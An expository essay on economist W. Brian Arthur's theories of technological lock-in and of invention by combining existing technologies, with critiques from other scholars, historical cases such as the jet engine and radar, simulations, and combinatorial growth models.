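# Brian Arthur on combinatorial invention and technological lock-in

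## Arthur's two theories and the questions they answer

W. Brian Arthur is a Belfast-born economist who has worked mainly at Stanford University and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. He developed two theories about technology and published their main statements in 1989 and 2009. His earlier theory, about adoption, is that when several new technologies compete for the same users, and each benefits new users more as its number of users grows, small early events can determine which one survives. His later theory, about origins, is that people make new technologies by combining existing ones, and some of the new technologies then become parts of later ones.

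### Rival technologies

Arthur trained as an electrical engineer, took a doctorate in operations research (the mathematics of planning and control) at Berkeley in 1973, and won a chair at Stanford at 37 as an expert on human fertility in poor countries. Technology was a side interest. Arthur (1994) recalls in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, his collected papers, that his teachers at Berkeley qualified every result in economics with the condition that returns must diminish at the margin. In copper mining, for example, miners exhaust the easy seams, each further ton costs more, buyers turn to other metals, and the market settles at a balance. He wanted to know what would happen if returns increased instead, but none of the professors seemed interested.

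Arthur came to the problem through biology. In the talk *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), he describes reading the French biologist Jacques Monod on chemical reactions with two possible end products, each of which speeds up its own formation. Whichever product gets ahead first shuts the other out. Economists had suspected since Alfred Marshall, in 1890, that markets could behave like this. If several firms in one industry all had falling costs, a single firm would end up with the whole trade, but Marshall could not say which one. Arthur stopped looking for a unique answer and treated the outcome as the result of a process over time, with small chance events pushing it one way or the other.

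The first full version of the lock-in theory is Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and no law tells drivers which side of the road to use. They use both sides at first, but one side happens to get ahead, everyone has a strong reason to join it, and soon all the cars are on that side. Arthur concludes that the winning side need not be the better one, that modest inducements will not move drivers off it, and that full knowledge of the drivers' preferences would not have let anyone predict it. He adds that a historian who explained the result by the merits of the winning side would be wrong. The rest of the paper applies these points to a model in which buyers choose between two technologies and arrive in an order that the observer does not know.

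Journals took six years to accept Arthur's paper. He tried the *American Economic Review* twice, under different editors, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in between. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, after a second appeal. (The Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur* says four journals turned it down, which does not quite match his own list.) IIASA, the research institute in Austria where he had developed the analysis, counts 14 rewrites. Arthur attributes part of the difficulty to the mathematics, which was too simple to impress as technique. Another part was hostility to the subject. Over lunch in 1987, one senior Berkeley economist told him that increasing returns did not exist, and another added that if they did, economists could not allow them, because every small industry would ask for a subsidy.

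Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, published in 1989, keeps the main conclusions of his 1983 working paper and goes further on expectations. In 1983 he had said that little could be concluded about buyers who try to guess what later buyers will do. By 1989 he had found that rational guesses can make the dominance of one technology worse. The political scientist and economist Scott Page, in an essay on the article for the Santa Fe Institute's press, counts more than 13,000 citations and credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. The model shows that lock-in is possible, but Arthur wrote in 1983 that nobody had yet shown whether any part of the actual economy behaves this way.

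Many economists first met the idea through Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, who published a short history of the QWERTY typewriter keyboard in 1985, four years before Arthur's article came out. The two came to the subject separately, though for some time afterwards people thought Arthur had formalized David's ideas. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path dependence* traces David's work to an older literature on equipment whose parts must fit together, and Arthur's to the analogy with feedback in the natural sciences.

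### The origin of technologies

In 1993, on what he calls an instinct, Arthur began to read about jet engines. The first ones were simple and modern ones have tens of thousands of parts, and he could find no general account of why technologies grow more complex or where they come from. He worked on the question for some thirteen years and told few people. He published the results in a *Research Policy* article, Arthur's *The structure of invention* (2007), and a book, Arthur's *The Nature of Technology* (2009, paperback 2011). In an interview for The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 138*), he traces the idea to the early 1980s, when he was reading about radar, radio and penicillin for his adoption theory and noticed that each consisted of things that already existed.

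Arthur defines his terms precisely in these works, and later arguments depend on them. A technology is any means to a human purpose, including sorting algorithms as well as power stations. A component is a part that carries out its own task, so it is also a technology. A phenomenon is a natural or logical effect, such as the fall of air pressure with height. A principle is the idea of using a phenomenon for a purpose, such as measuring height by air pressure. For Arthur, inventing means linking a purpose to a phenomenon through a principle, then solving the chain of smaller problems between the idea and a working device. He uses "combinatorial evolution" for the larger process in which technologies arise from combinations of earlier ones and then become parts of later ones.

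### Where each theory sits

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into three phases. Invention is the creation of a new technology, innovation is its commercial introduction, and diffusion is its spread among users. Arthur opens the 2007 article with this division and remarks that scholars have studied invention far less than the other phases. In the book, he similarly writes that there was good work on how people adopt technologies and how technologies spread, but no general theory of how they come into being. His later theory covers invention, up to roughly the point where a pilot version works and might be sold.

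The earlier theory fits loosely within the study of diffusion. Students of diffusion usually look at how a superior new technology displaces an inferior old one. Arthur looks at two or more new technologies competing to displace the same old one, as steam engines, electric motors and petrol engines competed to replace the horse in the 1890s. His technologies also change as they spread, because users gain experience and makers build it into better variants. This step-by-step improvement determines much of a technology's eventual shape, but neither theory explains it in detail. In the 2007 article Arthur sets it aside to concentrate on radical novelty, while granting that it is just as important economically. In the adoption model it appears only as a payoff that rises with the number of users.

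### What the forerunners lacked

Arthur does not claim to have discovered that inventions are combinations. On The Jim Rutt Show he reckoned that somebody rediscovers the idea every twenty years or so. The engineer Robert Thurston expressed it in the 1880s when writing about steam engines. Schumpeter had reached it by 1911, when he argued that an economy can change from within because producers keep combining materials and forces in new ways. But Schumpeter's subject was the economy, and Arthur found that he wrote only a few much-quoted sentences on how combination works.

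A group of American writers took the idea further in the 1920s and 1930s, in reaction against the view that inventions are the work of genius. They included the sociologists William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan and the historian Abbott Payson Usher. Gilfillan traced the ship from the dugout canoe to the steamship, invention by invention, with four pages on the origins of the gaff sail alone. Arthur accepts this history but points out that it covers only one line of descent. A theory of evolution would need to argue that all technologies descend from earlier ones and explain how they do.

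Usher offered a mechanism, based partly on experiments in which chimpanzees worked out that they could reach fruit with a stick. In his account, an inventor perceives a problem, circumstances bring together the materials for a solution, an act of insight follows, and the inventor then labours to work the insight out. Arthur calls this "frustratingly vague" because the crucial step depends on a lucky arrangement of events or thoughts. Usher's scheme cannot explain how the invention of radar differed from that of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Arthur is more critical of writers who apply Darwin's variation and selection to machines. He thinks their approach works for improvements, but no amount of variation in 1930s radio circuits would have produced radar, which rests on a different principle.

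The criticism of Usher is fair, but it also applies to Arthur to some degree. Arthur can say a good deal more than Usher about what an inventor is looking for and has to work with, but he admits that the moment when somebody connects a problem with a principle remains a mystery of the subconscious. So his theory explains what makes an invention possible much better than it explains who will make it, or when.

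### Path dependence, lock-in and contingency

Writers on technology often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, and a good deal of confusion follows.

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. Puffert gives the example of railway track. The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's routes, although engineers have mostly favoured a broader width. George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it, and later companies copied it so that their trains could run on connecting lines. The needs of modern trains alone therefore cannot explain the width.

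Arthur defines lock-in as a state in which small changes in cost or merit no longer alter which technology people adopt. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned QWERTY, and schools taught it, each because of the others, so a slightly cheaper or better layout would have won over hardly anybody. The established layout need not be worse than its rivals. Critics use the word more narrowly. In an essay on FindLaw, a legal reference site, lock-in means being stuck with something inferior although a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Driving on the right is locked in by Arthur's definition but not by the critics', since driving on the left is no better.

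A result is contingent if it could have turned out otherwise without anything important being different beforehand. The side of the road on Arthur's island is contingent, because a dog that ran out in front of the first few cars might have decided it. Arthur calls such happenings small events, meaning events too minor for an observer's model to include. He does not mean that nature is random. An observer with infinitely detailed knowledge could presumably have predicted the winning side, so contingency is relative to what an observer can reasonably keep track of, and people will disagree about that. The spread of English is a doubtful case. In the 2009 talk Arthur gives it alongside the road example and observes that a gambler in the 1700s would have bet on French becoming the world language. But he also attributes the spread of English partly to the rise of America, which was not a small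 event.

The three properties can occur separately. Arthur wrote in 1983 that the most common real case fits none of his models: people adopt a technology for sound reasons, conditions change, and by then too much equipment and habit depend on it. His examples, which include the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system, show lock-in with very little contingency. He also lists the British railway gauge as a sensible engineering choice that outlived its reasons, whereas Puffert attributes it to one man's habit. Whether the gauge counts as a reasoned decision or an accident depends on how much weight one gives to Stephenson's years working with coal wagons.

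### Three questions

Anyone who wants to know how far the course of technology could have been different has to ask three things, and they need separate answers:

- Will a given technology appear at all?
- What form will it take?
- Will that form last?

The car, for example, raises three separate questions: whether somebody would build a self-propelled road vehicle; whether it would run on steam, electricity or petrol; and how long the winning type would remain dominant.

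Arthur's theory of origins bears on the first question. A technology cannot appear until its components exist or can be made from things that exist. The jet engine, for example, had to wait for compressors, gas turbines and sufficiently precise machine tools. Arthur treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient. He denies that the sequence of new technologies is predetermined, because it also depends on when people discover phenomena, which needs arise, and who responds to them. The theory is therefore better for ruling out technologies that lack the necessary components than for predicting when a technology will appear.

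The adoption theory does not explain where competing technologies come from, because its model starts with two already on the market. It helps explain a technology's form only when several workable forms compete at once, and its permanence once one of them has won. The theory of origins has to answer part of the second question, because a technology's principle dictates some of its features whatever buyers do. Every radar set, for example, has to send out radio waves and pick up the echo.

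The two theories also connect, because chance adoption could affect which technologies are invented later. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, a magazine excerpt from his 2009 book, Arthur writes that if technologies had by chance appeared in a different order, the technologies built from them would also have been different. If that is right, an accident of adoption could shape later technologies, because the adopted technology becomes a component of them and its rival does not. Arthur gives no example there, and it is easy to imagine the opposite, with two orders of discovery producing the same stock of components and so the same things to build. His own favourite example gives some support to this second possibility. He told The Jim Rutt Show that Frank Whittle in England and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented the jet engine at very nearly the same time.

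## How an invention is assembled from existing parts

In his 2007 article, Arthur explains inventions like the jet engine by first describing what a technology consists of. A technology has a main assembly, the central group of components that carries out its principle. In a jet engine these are an air intake, a compressor, a combustion system, a turbine that drives the compressor, and an exhaust. Other components feed, control and protect them. The compressor, for instance, needs vanes that change angle with the airflow, and valves that stop compressed air from surging backwards. Each component is itself a technology, with its own principle and phenomenon. Arthur calls this recursiveness and estimates that there can be five or six layers.

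A phenomenon exists whether or not anybody has a use for it, and it need not be physical. Multiplying two sine waves, for example, gives

sin a · sin b = ½ [cos(a − b) − cos(a + b)]

Mixing a radio signal with a wave generated inside the receiver produces new waves at the difference and the sum of the two frequencies. This follows from a trigonometric identity that was true long before radios existed. The idea of using it to bring a high-frequency signal down to a frequency that ordinary circuits can handle is a principle, and it arose only after somebody wanted to receive radio signals.

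### When a new technology counts as an invention

Arthur defines a radically new technology as one that achieves a purpose through a principle new to that purpose. He uses the principle to separate invention from improvement because a technology's purpose, components and arrangement of components can all change without producing a new technology. Personal computers, for example, change their purposes all the time, their components often and the arrangement of those components occasionally, but they remain personal computers.

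Arthur classes James Watt's steam engine as an improvement, not an invention, because it worked on the same basic principle as Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine. Newcomen's engine condensed its steam inside the working cylinder, and Watt added a separate condenser. Arthur adds that an improvement can matter more to the economy than a pure invention, and that Watt's did. Radar counts as an invention because it used radio echoes to detect aircraft beyond the horizon, which defenders had previously done by listening for their engines. The turbojet also counts, because it replaced a piston engine and propeller with a jet of air from a gas turbine.

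These verdicts depend on how one describes the purpose. The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a radio device for preventing collisions at sea in 1904. If the purpose of radar is to detect distant metal objects, its principle was about thirty years old when the British began work on radar in the 1930s, but if the purpose is to detect aircraft, the principle was new. The level of description also matters. Watt's condenser is a technology by Arthur's own definition, and as a way of condensing steam without cooling the cylinder it looks like an invention. Arthur accepts that there are grey areas. Anyone counting inventions has to fix the purpose and the level beforehand, because different choices can produce almost any count.

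### Starting from a need or from a phenomenon

Some inventors start with a need that existing methods do not meet. In the 1920s aircraft designers realised that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. Piston engines ran short of oxygen there, even with superchargers to force air in, and propellers had less to push against. Arthur writes that people in the field have typically known of such a need for some time without seeing an answer. Somebody then turns the need into a technical problem. Whittle, for example, wanted a power unit that was light and efficient, made up for the thin air and, if possible, did without a propeller.

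Other inventors start with a phenomenon, usually a newly discovered one, that suggests a use. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895, and within two months he was circulating a picture of the bones in his wife's hand, which made the use obvious.

An inventor who starts from a phenomenon may not have to search for a principle, but still has to make the principle work. John Tyndall in 1876 and André Gratia in the 1920s both noticed that *Penicillium* mould held back bacteria, before Alexander Fleming saw the same thing in 1928. Arthur credits Fleming with a clear principle of use and with experiments aimed at a treatment. Making a drug also required isolating, purifying and stabilising the active substance and working out how to produce it, which took biochemical skills that Fleming lacked. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain did that work, and usable penicillin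 arrived 13 years after Fleming's observation.

### How each solution raises new problems

Whittle's search for an engine shows how an inventor moves between levels, weighing each idea along with the difficulties it would raise. In 1929 he considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan driven by a piston engine, all of which came from technologies with other uses. He found the answer when he realized he could drive the compressor with a turbine instead of a piston engine, so that the hot gas would turn the turbine and then leave as a jet. Afterwards he thought it odd that he had taken so long to see something so simple.

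Whittle's jet engine was simple only at the top level. One level down, the compressor had to reach a much higher pressure ratio than in the piston scheme, higher than existing compressors could achieve, and the combustion chambers overheated and distorted in early tests. A level below that, soot clogged the tubes that vaporised the fuel, and gas left the chambers at uneven temperatures. Whittle solved these problems by extending ordinary engineering. Arthur (1993), in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?*, called the design beautifully simple and said that the prototype worked well with a single moving part. This describes the design fairly but understates the problems in the early tests.

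The chain of problems was longer in the atomic bomb project. By the late 1930s many physicists knew that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy, so the principle was available. The difficulty was separating fissionable uranium, U235, from the chemically similar U238. One method was to pump uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass raises the ratio of U235 to U238 by a factor of 1.0043 at best. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent U235, so reaching 90 per cent takes about 1,660 passes in series even if every pass achieves this maximum, and Arthur writes of thousands of connected units. The gas also corroded the seals in the pumps and pipes, so engineers had to develop new seals from Teflon, then a new material.

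Several scientists had thought of the principle of radar by the 1930s, but radar needed a component that was itself an invention. This was the cavity magnetron, a tube that generates powerful microwaves, which Arthur considers the most important British contribution. John Randall and Harry Boot arrived at it by combining the high power of the older magnetron with the resonant cavities of another existing tube, the klystron. A wire loop analysed in Heinrich Hertz's book on electric waves, which Randall had recently read, suggested the shape of the cavity. Hans Hollmann in Germany had obtained an American patent on a cavity magnetron two years before Randall and Boot's work.

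The process ends when people can build a solution to every remaining problem.

### Why Arthur rejects Darwin for origins and keeps him for improvement

Arthur (2016), in *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*, distinguishes two meanings of evolution. In the first, all members of a group descend from common ancestors, which he thinks is true of technologies. In the second, lines of descent change gradually. Darwin explained both by the slow accumulation of small differences that natural selection preserves, but Arthur denies that new technologies arise this way.

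In his 2009 magazine essay *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur gives two examples besides radar of inventions that small variations could not produce. Steady changes to an aircraft piston engine do not produce a jet engine, and changes to electromechanical calculators did not produce the computer. Once they exist, helicopters and mobile phones do improve in a Darwinian way, because designers produce many variants, the better ones survive and later designs copy them. In biology, most change comes from small variations, although some bacteria share genes and larger structures such as the complex cell occasionally form by combination.

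Arthur was arguing against a large body of research. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes a wide range of scholars who study technological advance as an evolutionary process. These scholars also study how industries change and economies grow, where gradual improvement matters a great deal, so Arthur's objection applies to only part of their work.

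Whittle's example makes the contrast between invention and Darwinian evolution less sharp than Arthur suggests. Whittle reached the turbojet by swapping one component in an earlier scheme, which on paper is a small variation. His process differed from Darwin's because he was varying ideas, with no population of engines for selection to act on, and because he made the change for a purpose. The case against invention by blind variation is therefore stronger than the case against invention by small steps.

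### How a design grows, and why it lasts

The first version of a technology is usually crude. According to *Structural Deepening* (2020), an essay that applies Arthur's work to business planning, his 2009 book lists a kitchen chair, a clothes tree, window glass and sealing wax among the parts of the first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles. Makers then push for better performance until some component reaches its limit.

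Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, describes two responses to such a limit. Engineers may replace the component, as they did when they gave jet engines combustion chambers of better material and a different type of compressor. Or they may add something to work around the limit, which he calls structural deepening. Jet engine designers put several compressors in a row to raise the pressure. The compressors then had to cope with varying conditions, so the designers added guide vanes to regulate the incoming air and a control system to sense the conditions and move the vanes. High pressure could now blow air backwards, so they added bleed valves, which needed their own sensors and controls. Improving a technology thus involves the same recursion as inventing it.

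The result is the growth in complexity that first drew Arthur to jet engines. According to his 2008 slides, Whittle's 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts, while a modern engine has more than 22,000 and produces 40 to 50 times the power. On The Jim Rutt Show he said Whittle's engine had only 70 or 80 parts. Depending on which count is used, the number of parts has grown about seventyfold to nearly three hundredfold.

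His other example is the search for planets around distant stars. A planet makes its star wobble, which slightly shifts the colours in the star's light. Saturn moves the Sun at only about 3 metres per second. Geoff Marcy and Paul Butler of Berkeley passed the starlight through iodine vapour to give themselves a fixed scale for measuring the shift. The iodine's temperature drifted, so they added a system to stabilise it. They also wrote a program that used NASA data to correct for the Earth's motion. Between 1990 and 2008 the precision improved from about 50 metres per second to about 1. Arthur observes that progress of this kind often follows a remarkably regular curve, although nobody can predict which component will hold it back next.

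Eventually further additions bring little improvement. Van der Leeuw (2019), summarising the 2009 book in *Novelty, Invention, Change*, calls this last phase "lock-in and adaptive stretch". People keep stretching an old technology's performance because so much depends on it that a fundamental change is no longer realistic. Supercharging, which kept piston engines useful at greater heights for a while, looks like an example. Arthur's remark that first versions are crude suggests a second reason for lock-in. A new technology has to compete against decades of improvements to the old one, so it may perform worse at first even if its principle is better. The old technology can therefore become locked in without a lucky early lead.

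The phase ends when a new principle overcomes these obstacles. Arthur describes the piston aero-engine of the 1930s as "incurably complicated" by the time Whittle's simple jet engine replaced it. Engineers then began adding parts to the jet engine too.

### Whether "combination" excludes anything

In *An -ology of technology*, his review of Arthur's 2009 book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Dan Gordon bluntly asked whether anybody had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies and from natural phenomena. He also asked what the theory predicts and which rival theories it refutes.

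It is hard to think of an invention that would refute Arthur's claim about combination. A missing component does not count against the claim if people can make one, as they did when radar needed the magnetron. The discovery of a new phenomenon might look like an exception, and Arthur listed it separately from combination in his 2009 talk. In the magazine essay, however, he treats it as combination too, because people can only capture a phenomenon with technologies they already have.

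The claim rules out certain orders of events. Arthur quotes Ogburn's remark that nobody could have invented the streetcar with the material culture of the last ice age. A radar set built before anyone could generate radio waves would refute the theory. Nobody expected to find one, so this is a weak prediction, and Gordon is mostly right about this part.

Arthur's claim that inventors deliberately link a purpose to a principle is more open to exceptions than his claim that inventions combine existing parts, and he names fields where it is false. In combinatorial chemistry and synthetic biology, researchers make random combinations and test them for useful ones. Trading customs and legal systems often emerge by variation and selection, without a designer. If random search spread to other fields, Arthur's account of how inventors think would cover fewer inventions, but his claim about combination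 would be unaffected.

### Which combination an inventor will try

Even a small stock of parts allows far more combinations than anybody could test, so something has to narrow the choice. Felin and Singell argue in *Technology* that writers on combination have not explained what narrows it. They propose that theory does, in the everyday sense of an idea about causes. For example, if wind from a window blows papers off a desk, a person who thinks anything heavy would hold them down notices that the phone could serve as a paperweight. Without that idea, the phone would not have stood out.

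Felin and Singell direct this criticism mainly at *Explaining Technology* (2023), by Roger Koppl, Stuart Kauffman and colleagues, who attribute technological progress largely to tinkering. Koppl and his co-authors remark that the Wright brothers did not try combining "locomotives, ink pots, and mustard seeds" to make a flying machine. Felin and Singell ask how the brothers knew what to combine instead.

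The objection fits Arthur less well. Felin and Singell write that he derives novelty from variation and selection, but he rejects that explanation for radical inventions. He also gives foresight a large role. He argues that inventors think in terms of "functionalities", operations they know they can carry out. Around 1929, Ernest Lawrence was looking for a way to accelerate charged particles without extremely high voltages. He knew that electric fields accelerate particles and magnetic fields make them travel in circles. He then came across Rolf Widerøe's proposal to send particles through a long row of tubes, with a modest voltage adding speed at each gap. Lawrence calculated that the row would have to be impracticably long, so he used a magnetic field to bend the path into a circle and send the particles through the same two half-round tubes repeatedly. This design became the cyclotron.

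An inventor's training also influences the choice. Gary Starkweather wanted to use a laser to draw computer pages on a copier drum, but the laser was too heavy to swing back and forth thousands of times a second. He kept it still and moved the beam with a spinning many-sided mirror. The mirror's sides had to line up to within 6 arc-seconds, or 1/600 of a degree, and machining them that precisely would have cost too much. Starkweather, whose main expertise was optics, corrected the error with a specially shaped lens, though a mechanical engineer might well have chosen a different solution.

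Felin and Singell present the Wright brothers' work as experimentation guided by theory, and they cite the notes and letters that survive. Arthur said on The Jim Rutt Show that the brothers relied more on trial and error than on theory. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. By 1900 people already accepted the idea of a fixed-wing aircraft with an internal combustion engine, and Arthur's 2007 article lists four problems that remained: control and stability, wings with good lift, a light engine and an efficient propeller. Anyone with such a list knows what to vary and what would count as success, which is much of what Felin and Singell mean by theory. Their objection applies more strongly to the computer model of combinatorial evolution that Arthur built with Wolfgang Polak, because the program combines its parts at random.

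Still, Arthur has no method for ranking the candidates in advance. He notes that radar was far from the most promising idea at first when the British Air Ministry considered how to defend against bombers. The atomic bomb project began with four proposed ways of separating uranium, each with its supporters and sceptics, and ended up using a combination of methods. The people in charge could not pick a single winner, even though they had far more relevant knowledge than any general theory of invention could supply.

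The economist Arthur Diamond thinks combinatorial accounts also leave out the determination of particular people. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, also criticises Koppl and his co-authors, whose equation for the growth of technology has fixed values where he thinks human choices belong. One of his examples is the physicist Leo Szilard, whom Arthur uses to make a different point. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spread the idea widely among physicists, but it remained only an idea until the war created a need for it. Arthur does, however, write that will is the most necessary human ingredient in getting an invention to work.

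## How a growing stock of parts opens groups of inventions

Given ten parts, an inventor can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more. Each part is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections. Taking away the empty selection and the ten that contain a single part leaves 1,013. For n parts the count is

2ⁿ − n − 1

An eleventh part adds 1,023 combinations, because it can join any non-empty selection of the first ten. That is more than all the earlier parts allowed together, and the same is true of every later part. The count leaves out the different ways of arranging the parts, so it understates what people could try.

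The count alone implies acceleration but no bursts, since it treats all parts as equally useful. Bursts occur when several useful combinations lack the same part, because they all become possible when it arrives. Arthur and Polak give radio as an example in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). In 1912 engineers built an amplifier from the triode vacuum tube and other existing parts. With the amplifier they could make an oscillator, which generates pure sine waves, and then a mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. These parts led to continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, and so to broadcasting. Few parts lead to so many others, and Arthur said in his 2009 talk that most new technologies serve only their own purpose.

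Nearly all combinations of parts are useless. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) treat the 26 letters of the alphabet as parts and 38,970 English words as the technologies made from them, ignoring letter order and repeats. The letters allow about 67 million combinations. Even if every word used a different set of letters, fewer than one set in 1,700 would spell a word.

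A new part can even make inventions harder to find, because it adds useless combinations as well as useful ones. Fink and Teimouri compare this to gluing Lego bricks together. Gluing wheels to axles lets a child make more toys from a random handful of pieces, but if she also glues together pieces that only occasionally belong together, she makes fewer because she keeps running out of single bricks. Fink and Teimouri looked for the helpful kind of gluing in words, recipes and drug therapies, checking combinations of up to five parts. It helped in about 3 per cent of the letter combinations and 0.015 per cent of the ingredient combinations, but in 44 per cent of the drug combinations. Some 97 to 99 per cent of the helpful combinations were complete words, recipes or therapies. That fits Arthur's claim that components are themselves technologies, but it is evidence of which parts would be useful,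 not of how people arrived at them, since people don't coin English words by collecting the letters of shorter ones.

### Arthur and Polak's experiment

Dan Gordon asked in *Issues in Science and Technology* what Arthur's theory predicts, and granted that Arthur had offered a computer simulation in reply. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak ran the simulation at a Fuji Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto and published it in the journal *Complexity* in 2006. They used logic circuits as their technologies because a computer can work out exactly what any combination of circuits does. Arthur points out in *An Experiment in Evolution* that a computer could not easily judge whether combining papermaking with the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia, would be useful.

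The experiment starts with one component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Arthur and Polak also supplied a list of 87 logical functions that the circuits should perform. The simplest is NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and one of the hardest is adding two 8-bit numbers. At each step the computer picks up to 12 components, wires them together at random and tests the result. It keeps a circuit that comes closer to a listed function than any existing circuit, or that does the same job with fewer parts. Each circuit it keeps becomes available as a component in later steps.

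After 250,000 steps, about 20 hours of machine time, the computer had built circuits for adding two 4-bit numbers and for checking whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, though no single run produced everything. When Arthur and Polak cut the list to 13 functions useful for addition, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. The longer, more varied list gave a broad stock of parts but slow progress towards any particular device.

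Chance alone cannot explain how the computer found an 8-bit adder. The adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so there are 65,536 possible input patterns, each with 512 possible outputs. There are therefore about 10^177,554 possible functions, and only one of them adds correctly. The computer reached the adder by first building simpler circuits. One of these, labelled TECH-712, got the two higher digits of a 2-bit sum right and the lowest digit wrong, and a later circuit added the parts that corrected it. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, which adds three single bits, from the list of needs, the computer failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

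This is good evidence that complex combinations depend on simpler ones that were already worth keeping. But Arthur and Polak put the simpler needs on the list themselves, and chose ones that build on each other, as a large adder can be built from small ones. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the process worked less well and often failed to produce complex random functions at all. How far the result applies to real technology depends on whether human needs also progress from simple to complex. Arthur thinks they often do, and suggests that radar might not have developed without an earlier need for radio communication.

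In each run, little happened for long stretches until a key circuit appeared, and then others came quickly. Once the computer had found a circuit for OR, versions with three, four and five inputs soon followed. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders shortly after.

The order of invention also varied between runs, and it affected which parts later circuits were made of. In some runs the computer found implication (a circuit for "if A then B") before the simpler NOT, and then used implication in many other circuits. Its use declined later, as NOT and other simpler components became available. The effect of the early order faded partly because the computer substitutes a better circuit everywhere the old one occurs as soon as it finds one, whereas real users would have to rebuild their machines and retrain their staff.

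When a new circuit replaced an old one, the old circuit's parts also dropped out if nothing else used them and they met no listed need, and sometimes their own parts did too. Arthur and Polak compare these avalanches of removals to Schumpeter's "gales of destruction", as when cars replaced horses and left carriage makers and blacksmiths without work. Small avalanches were common and large ones rare, roughly following a power law. Arthur and Polak take this as a sign that the system behaves like a sandpile, on which one more grain can set off a slide of any size. They concede that the network was too small for avalanches to vary much in size, so this part of the result is only suggestive.

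### An equation for the whole stock of goods

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the counting argument into an equation for how many kinds of goods an economy has:

M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + …]

M is the number of types of goods at time t, so the left side is the number added in one period. C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M. The weights αᵢ get smaller as i rises, because it is harder to combine many goods successfully than few. P scales all the weights, so Pαᵢ is the probability that a given set of i goods yields a new good worth making. The first term covers changes to a single good, such as a better axe. The second covers pairs, such as the glider and the petrol engine that were combined to make the aeroplane.

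Koppl and colleagues set P at about 0.0006 and αᵢ at 1/(6i)², and ignored combinations of more than four goods. With those values, an economy of 50 goods gains about 0.28 of a good per period, and one of 100 goods gains about 4.4, more than fifteen times as much.

Without such small probabilities, the stock would grow absurdly fast. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) assume that every combination of two or more items succeeds and start with two items. (TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible, Kauffman's idea that what exists limits what can come next.) The stock goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸. With a low success rate, almost nothing happens for a long time. But each new item at least doubles the options, so the wait for the next one is at most half as long, then a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, explosive growth comes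 within about twice the time needed for the first new item.

Koppl and colleagues use this pattern to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years and that this was certain to produce a takeoff eventually. They see no need for special causes such as Calvinism or England's political settlement of 1688, and they regard the takeoff's time and place as largely accidental. To test the idea, they put M and historical population estimates into a standard formula for economic output. The resulting curve was close to world output from AD 1 to 2015.

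The close fit is weak evidence because, as Diamond argues, they chose the values of P and the weights to produce the right curve and had no independent measurement of either. He also objects that the limit of four goods is unrealistic, since even a pencil has five basic parts, but this is a weaker objection because a maker can join the parts in stages.

The claim that a takeoff is inevitable also doesn't explain when it happens. Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers who seize property or suppress inventions lower P, and retell a Roman story in which the emperor kills the maker of unbreakable glass to protect the price of gold. But they argue that any P above zero eventually brings a takeoff. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) showed that the average wait in a version of the model with random events is inversely proportional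 to P. If the wait is 1,800 years, halving P adds another 1,800. Differences in law and custom could therefore decide whether a country takes off in 1800 or long afterwards, which is much of what historians of the Industrial Revolution want to explain.

Goods also disappear, and the equation counts only net additions. Cortês and colleagues start with two items and a success rate of 1 per cent, and find that growth explodes after 85 steps. If 0.4 per cent of items disappear at each step, the explosion comes after 167 steps. If more than 0.5 per cent disappear, the stock falls to zero. Steel and colleagues proved that the random version always ends in explosion or extinction. Neither outcome resembles the past century, when income per head grew at a fairly steady rate.

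### Why growth does not run away

Weitzman (1998) had already argued in *Recombinant Growth* that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, because potential ideas are abundant. Somebody has to test each combination, as Edison did when he tried thousands of materials for his lamp filament.

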